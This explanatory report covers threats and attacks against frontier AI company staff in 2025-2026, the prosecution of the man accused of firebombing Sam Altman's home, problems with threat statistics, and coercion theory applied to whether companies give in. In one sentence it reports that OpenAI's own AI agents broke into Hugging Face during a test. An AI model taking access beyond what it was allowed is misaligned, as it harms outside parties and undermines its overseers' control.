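# Threats against leaders and staff of frontier AI companies, and their effect on company behaviour

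## Who could be threatened, by whom, and what for

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025 their leaders and staff have faced threats and a few acts of violence, including a petrol bomb thrown at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Threats against AI leaders and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Entrepreneur's *As Threats Against AI Executives Surge, Tech Giants Are Beefing Up Security*. That figure combines threats against people and buildings and has no starting number, so it is better evidence that threats increased than of their scale.

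Such threats may change how the companies behave whether or not anyone is hurt. A threatened company might only hire guards, or it might also publish less about its models, move a release date or deal differently with government. These changes would matter outside the industry because of what the companies hold and who inside them controls it.

### What the companies hold, and who controls it

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers learned in training, called the model weights, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why weights are worth stealing by comparing the costs of training and running a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. These figures are old,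 but the gap between them is what matters, because a thief pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions on use.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on the techniques behind AI progress, that stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use the technique. Companies can keep weights on guarded servers, but techniques are also in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ones can be explained in a few sentences of conversation.

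A person's power inside an AI developer depends roughly on their job. Executives and the board decide when to release a model, what to spend on security and whether to halt a project. Researchers have the technical know-how. Security and infrastructure staff manage access to the weights, code and buildings. Safety and policy staff test models for dangerous abilities, write the reports that disclose the results, and deal with regulators and legislators.

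In practice, security at a frontier AI company depends on whoever can reassign engineers as well as on the person with the security title. OpenAI has a chief information security officer, but in August 2026 an executive who oversees product development moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work, according to a person Reuters interviewed for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (The Indian Express). Employees with security worries had earlier gone to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

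A key person is anyone whose loss, absence or forced cooperation would change what the company can do or decides to do. Some key people are famous, while others are insiders (people with legitimate access to premises, systems or secrets) who are unknown outside the company. Companies can reduce the power of any one of them by requiring several people to approve a sensitive action, a rule called multi-party authorisation, so that forcing a single employee is not enough to carry it out.

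Threats bear on catastrophic risk because the people who might receive them also decide how a dangerous system is guarded, how thoroughly it is tested and when it is released to the public. If a model could help a stranger mount a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, a decision made out of fear could harm people far from the company. Fear might lead to tighter security and a slower release, or it might lead staff to keep quiet about hazards, and it isn't obvious which is more likely.

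An AI catastrophe could make this worse, because hostility to AI leaders might peak in the weeks when officials most needed candid information from them. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately rehearsed for a public revolt after such an event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water, according to an Axios report reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, though unnamed insiders are weak evidence for a date. OpenAI said that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

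### Threat, intimidation, coercion and targeted violence

A threat is a communication of intent to inflict harm, such as an email in which the writer promises to burn down an office. The word also covers lawful pressure, such as a threat to sue or resign, which is a different subject. American criminal law applies only to "true threats", and in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether the words would be taken as a threat. Courts have given three grounds for denying true threats free-speech protection: the fear they cause, the chance of actual violence, and the disruption that follows from the fear, which is the ground that matters for company behaviour.

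Intimidation is conduct meant to frighten, with or without a stated demand, such as repeatedly following a researcher home. Coercion is the use of a threat of harm to make someone meet a demand. For example, a caller might tell an executive that a relative will be hurt unless the company cancels a product. Threats of non-physical harm also count, as when a blackmailer threatens to reveal an affair.

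Targeted violence is violence against a person or place chosen in advance, which includes setting fire to an executive's house after picking it out but excludes a protester losing his temper in a scuffle. US agencies use the term less precisely. *Countering Violent Extremism* (2021), by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that the Department of Homeland Security had built a strategy around "targeted violence" without an agreed definition, using the phrase for attacks that need not be ideological. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, took the department to mean any attack on specific groups of civilians, whatever the motive. The FBI's *Making Prevention a Reality* (2017) gives examples ranging from stalking to mass shootings. Terrorism is narrower, since Homeland Security's definition requires a political, social, ideological or religious objective. Someone who attacks an AI executive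 over a lost job may therefore commit targeted violence without committing terrorism.

Attacks on the American government have often come without a prior threat, although people tend to expect threats to come first. *Attacks on Federal Government 2001-2013* (U.S. Secret Service, 2015) examined 43 attacks on federal sites and officials. One-third of the offenders had made threats or veiled references to harming the target, in letters, posts or conversation, but only three had threatened the target directly. All but one of the offenders had earlier behaved in ways the analysts considered concerning. This is the reasoning behind threat assessment, the practice of judging from someone's behaviour whether they are moving towards violence, and intervening before they act.

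The study started from attacks that took place, so it cannot show how many threats were not followed by an attack. Most of those attackers never threatened the target directly, so a company that receives no threats may still be in danger. Without a direct threat, a target also has little to comply with or refuse.

### Three aims, and whom each one reaches

**Anger, or a wish to stop AI.** *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) lists grievances over job losses, the power and water that data centres use, AI in warfare, and deaths that lawsuits blame on the technology, as well as fear of human extinction. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Gallup found that anger about AI among Generation Z had risen from 22% to 31% in a year. Nearly everyone who holds these opinions will never threaten anybody.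 The polls do suggest that hostility extends beyond people who fear human extinction, although the man accused of the attack on Altman's home allegedly carried a manifesto about it.

Someone acting from anger may not want anything a company could give. In a U.S. Secret Service (2023) study of public mass attacks, half of the attackers acted on grievances, and a grievance over something already done leaves little to negotiate. A company could comply with a demand to stop building AI, but its rivals would still be building it.

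Attackers here choose victims for their visibility. Nolan observes that Altman may be a target because he is the industry's best-known face. Ordinary employees are also in danger. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack people at its San Francisco offices. In nearly half of the federal attacks that the U.S. Secret Service studied, the offenders attacked people indiscriminately. The likely effects are fear, the use of guards, and people withdrawing from public view, and any change of policy would be a by-product.

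Some people make threats to win **a specific concession**. Suppose a caller tells a company's head of policy that her children will be harmed unless the company drops its support for a bill. He wants one act, so he targets someone with the authority to perform it, or a relative whose danger would move that person. Fame matters less. The expected effect is also narrower and easier to see, because the company either withdraws its support or doesn't. Thomas Schelling's theory of coercion addresses whether people give in to such demands, and centers on what the victim expects to happen after complying.

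Criminals, competitors and foreign states may threaten staff to get money, secrets or model weights rather than to change company policy. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribing and extorting staff. The experts it consulted disagreed considerably about how feasible it is to steal weights through staff, but agreed that insiders pose a serious risk. Expert judgement was firmer on know-how. Participants in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated getting it through staff as highly feasible, even for weak adversaries. Both findings are expert opinion rather than counts of cases.

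Thieves need access, so their natural targets are people who have it or who know the technique. OpenAI warns its employees that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop in cafés or feign romantic interest, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint. A security consultant told the newspaper that spies may also look for personal secrets to use as blackmail. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record audio through a device hidden in a conference room. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that the charge is for illegal recording and does not allege that he stole trade secrets or worked as a foreign agent. The reported charge also does not involve a threat to anyone, and spying of this kind should not count as coercion.

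Stealing a company's secrets works best when nobody notices, so the company reacts visibly only if it discovers the theft. An attack made in anger causes a public shock without any loss of secrets.

Real cases are not always easy to classify. Days after the attack on Altman's home, an intruder walked into Anthropic's lobby and warned that an executive was "going to be killed", according to Entrepreneur. Someone making a threat could say those words, but so could someone trying to prevent a murder, and the company had to respond before it could know which it was dealing with.

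### From a threat to a changed company

Threats could plausibly change a company's security practice, disclosure, release timing and cooperation with regulators. Each of these also changes for reasons unconnected with threats.

| Outcome | What would count as a change | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Security practice | More guards, tighter access to code and weights, engineers moved to security work | A hack, a spying case, pressure from government |
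| Disclosure | Thinner safety reports, authors' names removed, staff who stop speaking in public | Trade secrecy, legal advice, plans to sell shares |
| Release timing | A model held back, cancelled or hurried out | Failed safety tests, a competitor's launch, lack of computing power |
| Cooperation with regulators | More or less testimony, information or access for outside testers | New laws, lobbying strategy, a change of government |

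To attribute a change in a company's behaviour to threats, one needs evidence that someone made a threat, that a person at the company learned of it and perceived danger, that this person or the company made a decision because of the danger, and that something observable then changed. Some threats don't affect decisions. A security team may read a message and dismiss it, or an executive may be badly frightened and still release the model on the planned day. Leaders may also perceive danger without a threat against their company, if an attack elsewhere persuades them that they are next.

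The software company Palantir increased its budget for protecting executives by 150% to nearly $3 million in 2025, so the sevenfold surge in threats from February to May 2026 cannot explain the increase. Entrepreneur nevertheless cites it, along with an 85% rise to $5.6 million at Oracle, as part of the industry's response to the surge. Neither firm is a frontier developer. Anthropic's statement that it now runs round-the-clock security and tracks concerning behaviour is better evidence of a response, because it links these measures to the danger, though it does not give a start date.

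Other possible causes of a company's behaviour need the same attention as threats. OpenAI's transfer of engineers to security in August 2026 came a month after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and after outside researchers used a rival's model to get into OpenAI employees' accounts, as The Indian Express also reports. Either event would have been reason enough to move engineers, even without threats against staff. Lawful opposition, rather than violence, can also explain a good deal of what companies do. According to Nolan, local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed data-centre projects, worth $98 billion in total, between April and June 2025.

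The outcomes also affect one another. If a threat leads a company to tighten security, engineers might spend a month on access controls instead of the next model, which could delay its release even though no one chose to. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", which suggests that companies may also sacrifice security to stay on schedule.

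Disclosure will probably be the hardest of the four to trace. A chilling effect occurs when people withdraw from lawful speech or work because they fear the consequences, so it consists mostly of things people don't say or do. A researcher who turns down a conference invitation out of fear leaves no record of the reason unless she gives it.

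## The recorded threats and attacks since 2025

The public record since 2025 contains one serious attack on frontier AI companies' staff and several threats that ended without violence. Prosecutors attribute the attack to one man, whose case had not come to trial by July 2026. Much of what the public knows about the threats comes from police records that The Wall Street Journal read for *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, published that month.

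| Date | Incident | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A man allegedly threatened people at OpenAI's San Francisco offices | Press reports |
| 10 April 2026 | Petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, then an attempt to break into OpenAI's headquarters | State and federal charges; not-guilty plea to the state charges |
| 15 April 2026 | A man in Anthropic's lobby said that an executive was going to be killed | Police record; no arrest |
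| April 2026 | Online threat against the children of Anthropic employees | Police record; no arrest |
| June 2026 | A customer threatened to bring a pistol to Anthropic's office | Anthropic told the police |

### From the November lockdown to the summer of 2026

The November 2025 lockdown of OpenAI's San Francisco offices shows that a threat alone can disrupt a company's working day, but it is much weaker evidence that an attack was close. Activists were also holding sit-ins at OpenAI to protest the dangers of AI, according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*. Sit-ins may break the law, but they don't threaten anyone and should not be counted as threats.

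At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home and set an exterior gate alight. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. He told guards that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside", according to a federal complaint described by the Associated Press (Newsday, 13 April 2026). Nobody was hurt in either attack. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying incendiary devices and a document opposing AI. Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama carried out both attacks.

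Two days later, a gunshot was reported near Altman's house. It does not count as an attack on him without evidence that the shooter was aiming at him or his home.

On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope marked with the name of a senior executive. According to the Wall Street Journal, he also told the guard that he needed to warn someone, which makes it more likely that he was delivering a warning, however confused, than making a threat. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian news report, nevertheless grouped it with the attack on Altman's home as a second case of intimidation, and a careless count of threats could also include it.

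A man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted that he would skin employees' children as "punishment" for what he claimed was the theft of his work. Police classed this as a terroristic threat, a legal category that covers threats meant to terrify, whether or not they involve terrorism. They arrested nobody. The man said he had "no actual desire to physically harm anyone".

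In June, Anthropic's security staff reported an Oklahoma man to the police. He had written that he would come to the office with his pistol because the company would not refund his money or let him talk to a person. Of all the recorded threats, this one comes closest to coercion in the strict sense, because it tied a threat of harm to something the company could grant. He wanted a refund, not a change in how Anthropic builds or releases its models.

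San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records the Journal saw. These records cover only one city and only what companies chose to report, so they omit threats that employees deleted or companies handled privately. Anthropic may feature in so many of the known cases partly because it described its security work to the Journal, while OpenAI did not respond.

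On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a proposed data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing from a security research organisation, treats this shooting and the Altman attack as planned acts against symbolic targets. Gibson did not work for an AI developer, so the shooting is weak evidence about the danger to developers' staff, but it suggests that more than one person was prepared to use violence over AI.

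### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

California and the federal government are prosecuting Moreno-Gama separately. The federal complaint has two charges. Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives carries between five and 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm carries up to ten, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), which reprints the government's announcement. (Federal law counts a petrol bomb as a firearm.)

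The state case is more serious. It consists of about a dozen charges, according to *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Two are for the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard at his home. Prosecutors have also charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life.

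The main public dispute is over his intent, because attempted murder requires an intent to kill. Jenkins called the event a "targeted attack on Mr. Altman". His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime, at best" and said the only apparent damage was to a gate, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. Ward also accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. Jenkins replied that she would treat the case the same way whoever the victim was, The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* reported. Officials had not disclosed whether Altman was at home.

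The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama is probably the prosecution's most important evidence of intent. Its first part is titled "Your Last Warning". In it, according to the federal announcement, he advocated killing AI chief executives and their investors, listed names and purported addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman, and asked others to join him. He allegedly emailed a version to his former college on the day of the attack. These descriptions come from prosecutors and have not yet been tested before a jury.

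In April, a judge ordered Moreno-Gama held without bail. The judge also barred him from approaching or contacting Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to a second Associated Press article carried by Newsday (2026). Ward asked for a mental-health evaluation and a bail hearing, but Moreno-Gama stayed in custody. A prosecutor then complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward answered that she had handed over everything she intended to use, according to Courthouse News.

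Police also investigated whether he had help. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they were looking for an unidentified young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since she may not have known of any plan. It is more likely that he acted alone, but this will remain uncertain until police identify her or explain the call.

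The most recent hearing with published details, on 8 July, dealt partly with mental-health diversion. This Californian procedure, dating from 2018, lets some defendants leave custody for treatment if they show that a mental-health condition may have played a role in the crime (Saldaña, *New law will change how mental health diversion is granted*, 2026). The court heard that Moreno-Gama has a qualifying diagnosis, but Ward told reporters afterwards that the defence was not pursuing diversion "at this time" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No judge had therefore ruled on it.

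At the same hearing the judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, so that question was still undecided three months after the arrest. The preliminary hearing was originally set for 15 May and was moved after Moreno-Gama asked for more time.

It is also undecided whether the attack was terrorism. Neither of the two federal charges is a terrorism charge, but in the federal announcement US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted only the second half of this sentence, so its readers would think he had already decided.

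### What moved the attackers

**Fear of extinction** is the best-supported motive, though only in the Altman case. The complaint quotes Moreno-Gama's document on AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". About two years before the attack, he joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, where he posted roughly 34 messages. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, although someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Soufan Center looked at his wider online activity and describes an interest in AI safety that grew into a belief in an existential threat and then an endorsement of martyrdom.

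The document lists several executives and investors, which fits hostility to the whole industry better than a personal grievance against Altman, though the attack came days after *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of him. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which also warns about AI's risks, condemned the violence. Few of the many people who fear AI have attacked anyone, so that fear alone cannot explain the attack.

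AI companies' own warnings may have contributed to this fear. Nolan argued in Fortune (2026) that the companies' messaging is partly responsible for hostility to AI, because their executives have spent years warning that the technology could cause mass unemployment and even extinction. This is a reasonable explanation for the public's anxiety, but there is no direct evidence that an executive's statement led Moreno-Gama to act.

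The defence attributes the attack to **mental illness**. Ward said that Moreno-Gama is autistic, was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026 and had more than one diagnosis. His parents said that he had recently developed mental-health problems and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. Because the treatment began before his arrest, it is less likely that lawyers invented the illness afterwards. It is less clear whether the illness caused the attack, and no expert has been cross-examined about that in open court.

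Matt Cobo, the FBI's acting head in San Francisco, said the attack was planned and targeted, "not spontaneous". That does not rule out psychosis, because a person can plan carefully on the basis of a delusion. The extinction motive is also compatible with psychosis, since a man who is ill may take the content of his fears from a public debate. In that case it is a mistake to ask which was the "real" motive. The distinction still matters a little to a company, because a change of policy is unlikely to calm someone in a psychotic crisis.

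**Imitation** of an earlier killing is a less well supported explanation, but it is more than a guess. In December 2024 a gunman shot and killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York. Prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione with the killing, and he gained admirers online. Before the attack on Altman's home, Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to The Week's *AI*. The post is good evidence that he had the killing in mind as a model, but it doesn't show that he would have done nothing without it. A model also explains the choice of method and victim better than the reason for acting, which he could have taken from the debate about extinction.

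The Soufan Center found messages supporting Moreno-Gama that resembled the support for Mangione, though there were far fewer of them. The messages don't show what Moreno-Gama wanted, but they matter for future attacks because an imitator might hope partly for public approval. Moreno-Gama himself seems to have wanted imitators. In the document that prosecutors describe, he allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to advocate that others kill.

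**Anger over jobs** is common but nearly absent from the known cases. In a Quinnipiac University survey of about 1,400 American adults in March 2026, reported by The Wall Street Journal, 55% said that AI was doing more harm than good. The Journal also quotes a laid-off designer who links job losses to people "setting warehouses on fire". The Soufan Center found much online commentary about automation and the concentration of wealth. But nobody has produced evidence that Moreno-Gama acted over a lost job. The man who threatened employees' children complained of stolen work, the Oklahoma man wanted his money back, and the note at Gibson's house was about data centres. Job losses may well explain why the public is hostile, but on present evidence they don't explain any particular attack or threat against a developer's staff.

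The two Anthropic threats show that some of the danger has little to do with AI itself. Any large company with rejected applicants and angry customers receives messages like these, and they would probably continue even if every dispute over AI safety ended.

### Where the sevenfold figure comes from

Liferaft, a company that scans social media and the dark web (hidden sites that ordinary browsers cannot open) for large corporations, made the count that showed the sevenfold rise, which covered only digital threats. Its chief executive, Jonathan Graff, told the Journal he was surprised at how bad things had become in so short a time. The number of threats then declined somewhat in June.

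Neither the Journal nor Il Post gives the number of threats at the start or the end, or Liferaft's definition of a threat, so the sevenfold rise could be from ten to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. The starting week also matters. If the weekly count usually moved between ten and 30 and happened to be ten in late February, a later count of 70 would be seven times the starting week but only three and a half times the usual level of 20. Il Post reports that the increase was faster than Liferaft had expected from earlier trends, which is some evidence that the rise was not just the result of a quiet February.

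Without a definition, it is unclear who and what the count includes. An analyst who counts wishes such as "I hope their data centre burns" as well as threats such as "I will burn it down on Friday" will get a much larger total than one who counts only threats. It is also unclear whether the total is of people or of posts. If 50 people repost one violent message, a count of posts could rise by 50 although only one person wrote the message. The attack on Altman's home happened in the middle of the period, so some of the increase may be reactions to it, including from people who cheered.

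A large share of the threats Liferaft counted may be against buildings. The Soufan Center surveyed hostile content and found that the most common online threat was physical sabotage of data centres, and that only a small, though growing, number of comments were violent at all. Its sample differed from Liferaft's, so the proportions may not carry over, but the findings still make it unsafe to read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold increase in danger to executives, let alone to ordinary employees.

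Liferaft's business also depends on companies worrying about threats, which is a reason for caution about its unpublished method. However, it also reported the June decline, which a firm that only wanted to alarm its customers might have left out. The Soufan Center separately found that direct threats had increased, which supports the direction of the trend, but the only estimate of the size of the increase is Liferaft's.

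Closer monitoring can raise the number of recorded threats even when people's behaviour hasn't changed much, because that number depends on both how many threats people make and what share of them an analyst finds. Suppose people post 1,000 threats in February and an analyst finds 10% of them, which gives a count of 100. In May people post 2,000, and the analyst, now searching more sites with better tools, finds 35%, which gives a count of 700. The count has risen sevenfold, although the number of threats posted has only doubled.

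The Journal does not report whether Liferaft searched in the same way throughout the period. A company worried by the April attack would have had good reason to ask for a wider search, which could account for some of the rise in the count at that time.

The same problem affects the companies' own records. Anthropic told the Journal that it has had round-the-clock security since 2024, so that measure cannot be a response to the surge of 2026. It also keeps a list of people whose behaviour causes concern, which already included several of those involved in the incidents it reported to police. This is some evidence that the process picks out people who later cause trouble, but judging how well would require knowing how many people on the list are harmless. In September 2026, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that the company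 was building a system to monitor anti-AI activism. If the system goes into use, Anthropic will probably find more hostile messages, and its figures from before and after will not be comparable. Lawful protest may also be filed with threats, which would make the count larger and less informative.

### How much one attack can show

The Journal reviewed the police records and reported a surge of violent rhetoric and threats, but only one "serious attempt at harm". It is hard to estimate from a single event how often such attacks will happen. If attacks occur independently and at a steady average rate, one attack in the 19 months from January 2025 to July 2026 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per 19 months. Counting the shooting at Gibson's house as a second attack changes the interval to roughly 0.2 to 7.2, which is still too wide to use for planning.

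Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that one attack doesn't make another more likely. If attackers imitate each other, attacks will tend to cluster, and a quiet year will be poor evidence of safety. The shooting at Gibson's house and the firebombing at Altman's were four days apart, but that could be chance, and nobody has shown that one attacker knew of the other.

The large number of online threats also can't make up for the small number of attacks when estimating the risk of violence, because that would require knowing how many threats precede an attack. The Altman case doesn't provide that information, since nobody has reported that Moreno-Gama sent a threat to Altman or OpenAI beforehand. The only known statements are a forum message that someone found ambiguous and a remark about "Luigi-ing" executives. This fits the Secret Service's finding that people who attacked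 federal targets seldom threatened them directly. Threats could therefore rise sevenfold with no change in the number of attacks, and an attack could come from someone who had made no recorded threat.

In a study for the West Point journal *CTC Sentinel*, summarised by the Soufan Center, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage suggests that as technology executives become harder to reach, attackers may turn to less protected people, such as local officials who approve data centres. The shooting at Gibson's house is consistent with this, but it happened four days before the attack on Altman's home, so it cannot have been a reaction to the security added after that attack. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, attacks on executives could fall without hostility falling, and a record limited to AI companies' staff would miss the new targets.

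## When threats make an organisation comply

The Oklahoma man wanted a refund, which Anthropic could have paid, but hardly anyone else known to have threatened an AI company has asked for something it could give. This affects how companies are likely to respond, because giving in only makes sense if the person making the threat wants something and will stop once he gets it.

### What a coercive threat needs

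The economist Thomas Schelling set out much of the theory in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about military strategy in the nuclear age. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes coercion from brute force. A burglar who breaks open a safe uses brute force, while a robber who makes the owner open it uses coercion and needs the owner's cooperation. The owner has to know what the robber wants, and to believe that the robber will hurt him if he refuses and leave him alone if he complies. If he expects to die either way, he has no reason to open the safe. A killing meant only to remove a nuclear scientist from a weapons programme is brute force in this sense, because the killers don't need the victim to do anything.

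Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling coined the word compellence for a threat meant to make someone change what they are doing. Compellence is usually harder because a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "stay where you are" is clear. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, because otherwise the victim can keep putting off compliance, and the deadline has to leave enough time to comply.

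The threat must also be credible. Someone making a compellent threat often has to start hurting the victim before the victim believes him, so he needs to be able to keep up the pressure and to stop it on request.

Assuring the target that compliance will end the threat may be the hardest part. Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers have trouble with this. A blackmailer still has the photographs after he is paid, and his victim has only his past conduct to judge whether he will demand more. If he is an anonymous stranger, the victim doesn't know even that.

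Governments can neglect these conditions too. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, pointed out that Western leaders had punished Russia for invading Ukraine without saying exactly what Vladimir Putin would have to do for the sanctions to end.

Most demands on AI developers would be compellent, because the companies are already training and selling models. A demand to "stop building dangerous AI" doesn't specify which models, by what date, or who would decide whether the company had stopped. A message telling one researcher not to speak at a conference is a deterrent threat, and she knows exactly how to comply.

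### A rule for deciding whether to give in

Suppose the target of a threat cares only about its expected losses. Let p_refuse be the chance of an attack if it refuses the demand, p_comply the chance if it complies, H the harm an attack would do, in money, and C the cost of complying. Refusing costs p_refuse × H on average. Complying costs p_comply × H, plus C. The target should therefore comply only if

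(p_refuse − p_comply) × H > C

The case for complying depends on how much it reduces the danger, which may be very little even when the danger is great. If the attacker will come either way, the chance of attack after refusing (p_refuse) equals the chance after complying (p_comply), and complying has no benefit, however terrible the attack would be. Schelling's conditions all affect the difference between the two chances, because a credible threat raises p_refuse, while a clear demand and a believable assurance lower p_comply.

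Suppose an attack would cost a company $500 million, and the chance of one is 4% if the company refuses to delay a model and 3% if it agrees. Agreeing is then worth 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. If the company took in $20 billion a year, that would be a little over two hours' revenue, far less than a serious delay would probably cost. A delay costing $100 million would be worthwhile only if agreeing to it cut the chance of attack by at least 20 percentage points.

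Now suppose an employee has received a threat after appearing on television. She values the harm from an attack at $10 million. Declining the next interview would lower her chance of being attacked from 0.2% to 0.1%, so declining is worth $10,000 to her. Most people would give up an interview for much less than that, so she declines.

The rule therefore predicts that threats will produce small personal concessions before they change company policy. Staff would stop speaking in public, take their names off papers or leave for other jobs, while the company went on releasing models. Schelling describes a similar pattern in wartime London. In 1940 Winston Churchill worried that German bombs would make Londoners panic. The bombs could coerce individuals into staying away from work, but for Churchill's government they caused inefficiency, and fear of a few casualties was not going to change its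 decisions.

Silence is also a concession, and an employee who declines interviews can learn almost nothing from her own safety about whether silence protects her. She will almost certainly not be attacked, and she may credit her silence, but she would have had a 99.8% chance of being safe if she had kept talking.

The rule leaves out reputation. A company that gives in may teach other people that threats work. Suppose agreeing to the delay makes a second attack costing $500 million, this time by an imitator, one percentage point more likely. That costs the company $5 million on average, which cancels the whole benefit of agreeing even if the delay itself is free.

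It also leaves out fear. A frightened person may not distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 5% chance, and may give up far more than $10,000 to feel safe. A threat can also have the opposite effect, if it makes someone angry enough to refuse a minor concession.

A company may also have a **duty to protect its staff** whatever a cost-benefit calculation shows, and its managers may refuse to put a price on an employee's life. This makes guards and time off more likely. It could also lead the company to change a policy if managers come to believe the policy is putting people in danger.

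A more troubling omission is that H and C may fall on different people. An executive who decides whether to comply while his children are in danger bears much of H himself, while the shareholders bear most of C. If he owns 0.1% of the company, a $50 million delay costs him $50,000. If agreeing to the delay lowers the probability of the harm by one percentage point, and he values avoiding that harm at $10 million, the reduction is worth $100,000 to him. He therefore gains by agreeing to a delay that is bad for the company. Multi-party authorisation helps because he would have to persuade colleagues who are not in the same danger.

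### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies, and had worked in relative obscurity for 45 years, according to Reference for Business' *Huntingdon Life Sciences Group plc*. In 1997 a British television documentary showed staff abusing its animals. Two years later activists began a campaign called Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC). Its stated aim was to put Huntingdon out of business, Green (2004) told the US Senate on behalf of Chiron, a drug company that SHAC had also targeted.

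Huntingdon could not meet that demand and continue to exist, so C was the value of the whole company. The activists had much more to gain by threatening the businesses Huntingdon relied on. A bank could drop Huntingdon at little cost, and anyone could check whether it had. The activists also had a reason to leave the bank alone afterwards, because they wanted the next bank to expect the same treatment. If a bank earned $200,000 a year from the account (an invented figure) and feared an attack that would cost it $50 million, it would gain by leaving if that cut the annual chance of attack by more than 0.4 percentage points.

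Taipei Times (2004) reported that by August 2004 Huntingdon had lost its insurers, its bank and its largest shareholders, and that even taxi drivers and delivery workers loosely connected to it had become targets. The pressure could also reach companies with only distant links to Huntingdon. In 2005 the Canadian brokerage Canaccord Capital dropped Phytopharm, a British drug developer that activists linked to Huntingdon, after someone firebombed a Canaccord executive's car.

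The Bank of New York, however, kept handling the American trading of Huntingdon's shares despite continual pressure, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001). Some suppliers may have left because they feared bad publicity, which the activists could have created by lawful protest, so the list of departures may overstate what violence achieved by itself.

The campaign's most striking success came at the New York Stock Exchange. Huntingdon had moved its shares to a new American parent company, Life Sciences Research, which was due to start trading there on 7 September 2005. Minutes before the market opened, the exchange's president told Huntingdon's chief executive, Brian Cass, that she was postponing the listing, according to The Scientist's *Animal extremists get company delisted*. She didn't say why. "They didn't make it clear to us what their process was," the parent company's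 finance chief said in Las Vegas Sun's *Life Sciences listing postponed amid protests*.

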